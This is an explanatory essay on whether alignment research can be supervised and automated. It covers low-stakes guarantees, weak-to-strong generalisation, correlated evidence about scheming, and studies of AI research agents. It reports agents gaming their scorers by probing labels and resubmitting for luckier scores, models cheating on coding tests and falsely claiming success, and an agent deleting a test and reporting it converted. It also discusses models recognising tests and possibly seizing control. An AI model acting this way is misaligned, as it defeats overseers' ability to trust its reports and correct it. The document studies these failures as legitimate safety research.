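A verifier that fails on a few problems may be good enough if no small number of problems matters much. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, calls a setting *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average performance over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

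### When no single decision matters much

A program that sorts a company's incoming emails can be supervised fairly well even when only its average performance is known. When customers start writing about a new product, the program will make mistakes for a while. Staff can then sort some of the new emails by hand and retrain the program on them. Nobody has to predict the new emails, and the mistakes made in the meantime do little harm.

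Christiano's target compares the system with an *aligned* one, which is about equally capable and does what people want. After T decisions, the total utility (the value of the results to people) should be within

O(pk√T)

of what the aligned system would have achieved. Here p is the most that one decision can cost, and k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. The O means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. The permitted total loss grows with T, but the loss per decision is at most about pk/√T, which shrinks. For example, with p = $10, k = 100 and a constant of 1:

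| Decisions | Limit on total loss | Limit per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $0.10 |

The first row doesn't help, because no decision can cost more than $10 anyway. The guarantee is useful only after the system has made many more than k² decisions.

The argument for the target depends on splitting the total loss into losses from single decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the system gives output y at decision t and an aligned system makes all later decisions. If the system outputs yₜ where an aligned system would output yₜ*, the loss from decision t is Uₜ(yₜ*) − Uₜ(yₜ), and these losses add up to the total. Training that keeps reducing the loss on recent decisions therefore limits the total. For convex learning problems, a standard training method provably keeps the total loss over T decisions within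 a constant times √T. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, so Christiano has only an informal argument that they will behave similarly.

The argument fails if a single decision can be catastrophic. If one decision could cost $10 billion instead of $10, the system would need about 10^26 decisions, instead of 100 million, to bring the limit down to 10 cents per decision. Even that assumes people can still retrain the system after such a decision, so Christiano's setting excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

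In a low-stakes setting, people can judge a random 1% of decisions instead of all of them. If training gives each of those judgements 100 times the weight, the training signal is still right on average, but noisier. The judgements still have to be good, though. Suppose reviewers consistently overrate one kind of answer by 20 cents, and the system learns to give it every time. Over 100 million decisions this costs $20 million, twice the limit in the table. This loss grows in proportion to T, so more decisions don't help.

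The setting doesn't rule out serious harm either. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things could still get steadily worse through many small decisions.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

Where people can't judge even a sample of the outputs, developers can train a system on tasks with known answers and hope that it does equally well on the others. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an experiment, called *weak-to-strong generalisation*, that imitates part of this problem. A weak model stands in for the human supervisor, and a stronger model is trained on the weak model's labels, some of which are wrong. The stronger model often became more accurate than its supervisor instead of simply copying its mistakes.

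Researchers measure success by the *performance gap recovered*:

(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak model's accuracy)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 80% when trained on true ones. The strong model trained on weak labels has then recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

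In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents look for better ways to do this. The strong model, with about 4 billion parameters, had to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, using labels from a model about an eighth its size. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered at most 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

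The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method works on new data. Applying the methods to other tasks is a better test. The best one also worked for judging mathematics and code. Another worked for mathematics but not for code, because it relied on the strong model's initial guesses, which were poor for code. When the researchers used one of the top methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

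The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some changed their prediction for one test example at a time and watched the score, which revealed the true label. On the coding task, some ran the programs instead of learning from the weak labels. Some shortcuts even worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside to test generalisation.

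All of these tasks have known answers, because the gap can't be calculated without them. The experiments therefore can't directly show whether good behaviour carries over to tasks that people can't judge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of developers who want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those predictions are easy to score. But if the tests don't measure honesty, the system may learn only to predict the results of bad tests.

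One reason for optimism is that models already write well, although nobody can specify good writing. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can recognise good writing when they read it, so their feedback is a usable training signal. The doubtful cases are *hard-to-supervise tasks*, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

### Why errors in alignment research may go unnoticed

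Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, involves several such tasks. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, consider a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research. Each generation of agents helps judge whether the next is safe to use. This produces an estimate of the probability that the new model is *scheming*, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective.

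A plan to have AI agents do alignment research could fail even if the agents are not scheming, because nobody can measure the alignment of a very capable model directly. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how well the results apply to the model they care about. If people judge this badly, agents trained on their feedback will too.

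People also make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers are testing for. Agents may also produce so much work that people have to rush their reviews.

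Current models sometimes misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. The rates seem much lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests.

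Anyone who reads the log of that session can see what happened. But if an agent draws the wrong conclusion from a sound experiment, the log may contain no sign of the error.

### Ten papers with the same assumption

A safety assessment can also reach a wrong conclusion from studies that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with some evidence that a new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, their combined evidence makes scheming very unlikely. But they may all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

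Suppose, for example, that before reading the papers we put the chance that the model is scheming at 20%. Suppose also that a model that isn't scheming passes every paper's test, and one that is scheming passes each test half the time.

- If the ten tests are independent, a scheming model passes all of them with probability 1/1,024. Once the model has passed them all, the chance that it is scheming is about 0.02%.
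- Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes every test. After ten passes, the chance that it is scheming is about 2.5%, roughly 100 times as high.

Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change the second figure, while a single study that doesn't depend on the theory could lower it much more. The problem resembles clustered errors in a sample of patients. An auditor who knows which patients came from the same hospital can estimate how correlated their errors are, but perhaps nobody knows which assumptions ten research papers share, especially if copies of one AI model wrote them all.

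Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a similar structure. The company considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about, and gives four supporting claims. Experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of the training these models actually received each make it only "somewhat unlikely".

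Four moderately strong reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are different enough. But the report also lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, both the tests of current models and the experience with earlier ones could be less reassuring than they seem.

Debate and similar methods don't yet solve this problem. They can break an assessment into smaller questions, but someone still has to combine the answers, many of which are probabilities that depend on one another. Experts may also still find some of the smaller questions hard to judge, such as how relevant an experiment on a weaker model is.

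### Results that are unsafe to verify

Science often corrects its mistakes by further testing. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. They changed their minds only after the experiments of Albert Michelson and Edward Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The delay did little harm, and nobody was in danger when an experiment contradicted the aether theory.

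Some conclusions about AI can't be tested this way. Suppose researchers conclude that a very capable model would not seize control of a company's computers if it had the chance. The most direct test is to give it the chance, but if the conclusion is wrong, the test could be catastrophic. Researchers can use a simulation instead, though the model might recognise it, or test a weaker model, which might behave differently. In Christiano's terms, such an error can make p enormous, and researchers may have no chance to retrain the model.

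Ordinary use can provide good evidence about a model, but this evidence too becomes available only after release, when the company has already taken the risk. In March, for example, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because people had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

### How much of the research people can judge

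Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), he argues that people can evaluate much of this research about as well as they evaluate other science. He distinguishes three kinds of work:

- Some research tries to improve a number, such as the rate at which a model gives in to a user's false beliefs.
- Other research resembles ordinary experimental science. Experts have to interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation by using it to predict the next experiment.
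- Conceptual research includes overall safety strategies and arguments about dangers that nobody can test yet. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, and their record at this is much weaker.

Carlsmith expects the second kind to be the most useful. If AI systems could do experimental alignment research as well as the best human experts, they could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, including when it does conceptual work. Conceptual work can also become experimental. Debate, for example, was mostly a conceptual proposal in 2018, and researchers have since tested it on people and models.

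He adds that besides checking the finished research, reviewers can study the system that produced it, for instance by examining its internal workings or how its behaviour changes from one kind of task to another. Similarly, people trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right, but such evidence is harder to get about an AI system.

Much of Carlsmith's argument is compatible with that of Bowkis and colleagues. He agrees that combining many results into one judgement of risk is partly conceptual work. But he thinks people may be able to do most of the conceptual work needed to build AIs that do research at an expert level, whereas Bowkis and colleagues think flawed judgements affect even experiments that look routine. Companies also have strong financial reasons to solve the evaluation problem, since they want to automate biology, business strategy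 and other work that is hard to score. Carlsmith notes that mistakes in those fields may be less dangerous.

### What automated researchers can do with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train faults out of a small open model. They chose ten faults that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them.

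For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark. Twenty-eight people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years proposed methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

That comparison favours the agents. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. The hidden benchmark is stronger evidence, because the agents never saw it.

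The study also shows that an average can hide a side effect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. According to an online version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, this check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance.

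In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The experiment is closer to the situation that matters, in which a weaker system helps align a stronger one, but the score covers only the ten known faults.

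A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the study's reported methods came from these attempts. However, the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the researchers warn that a more determined agent might manipulate the scoring.

Carlsmith's optimism about work with a clear score is therefore well supported. The study doesn't test Bowkis and colleagues' argument, because the researchers deliberately chose problems where benchmarks can show what works. If nobody has noticed a fault yet, the agents have no benchmark score to improve.

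### Two papers that their judges rejected

Open-ended research is harder to score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found judges with unusual expertise by using two papers that were not yet public, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting changes in a model's input data. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 received each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

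One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had started with ideas similar to the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.

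The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In 15 rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record, with *a* = 0 and *r* = 100%. The record is therefore weak evidence that AI can judge research better than it can do it.

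Other AI reviewers are more lenient, and one of the external tools recommended accepting early drafts. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), an automated reviewer gave papers by Anthropic's agent Claude Code an average score of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 for human conference submissions. Agents trained on such scores might learn to exploit the reviewer, as Kenton and colleagues' model did with its judge.

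Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The judges knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. But a repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems. The agents didn't hide or misrepresent their results, so their failures came from poor research judgement, not cheating. Newer models may do better. Experts could easily see that this work was bad, but Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about later systems whose mistakes experts would miss.

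### An outside review of a safety claim

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right in its main conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

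In Christiano's terms, limited capabilities keep p small. As long as a model can't cause catastrophic harm, developers can learn from its mistakes and retrain it, even if they can't prove that it is aligned. But this reason for confidence weakens as models become more capable, and better average scores on alignment tests don't make up for that. Anthropic's report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and developers can correct their mistakes only about the reversible ones.

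The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers also had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought these models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

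However, more access can't make up for missing methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training made it safer or only taught it to do well on benchmarks.

Researchers can at least measure how well people review safety research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. This would resemble the planted errors in radiotherapy plans and would give an estimate of *a* for the reviewers. To include naturally occurring mistakes, researchers could give agents problems that people have recently solved but whose solutions are not in the agents' training data. They could then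 test whether reviewers who don't know the solutions can tell right answers from wrong ones.
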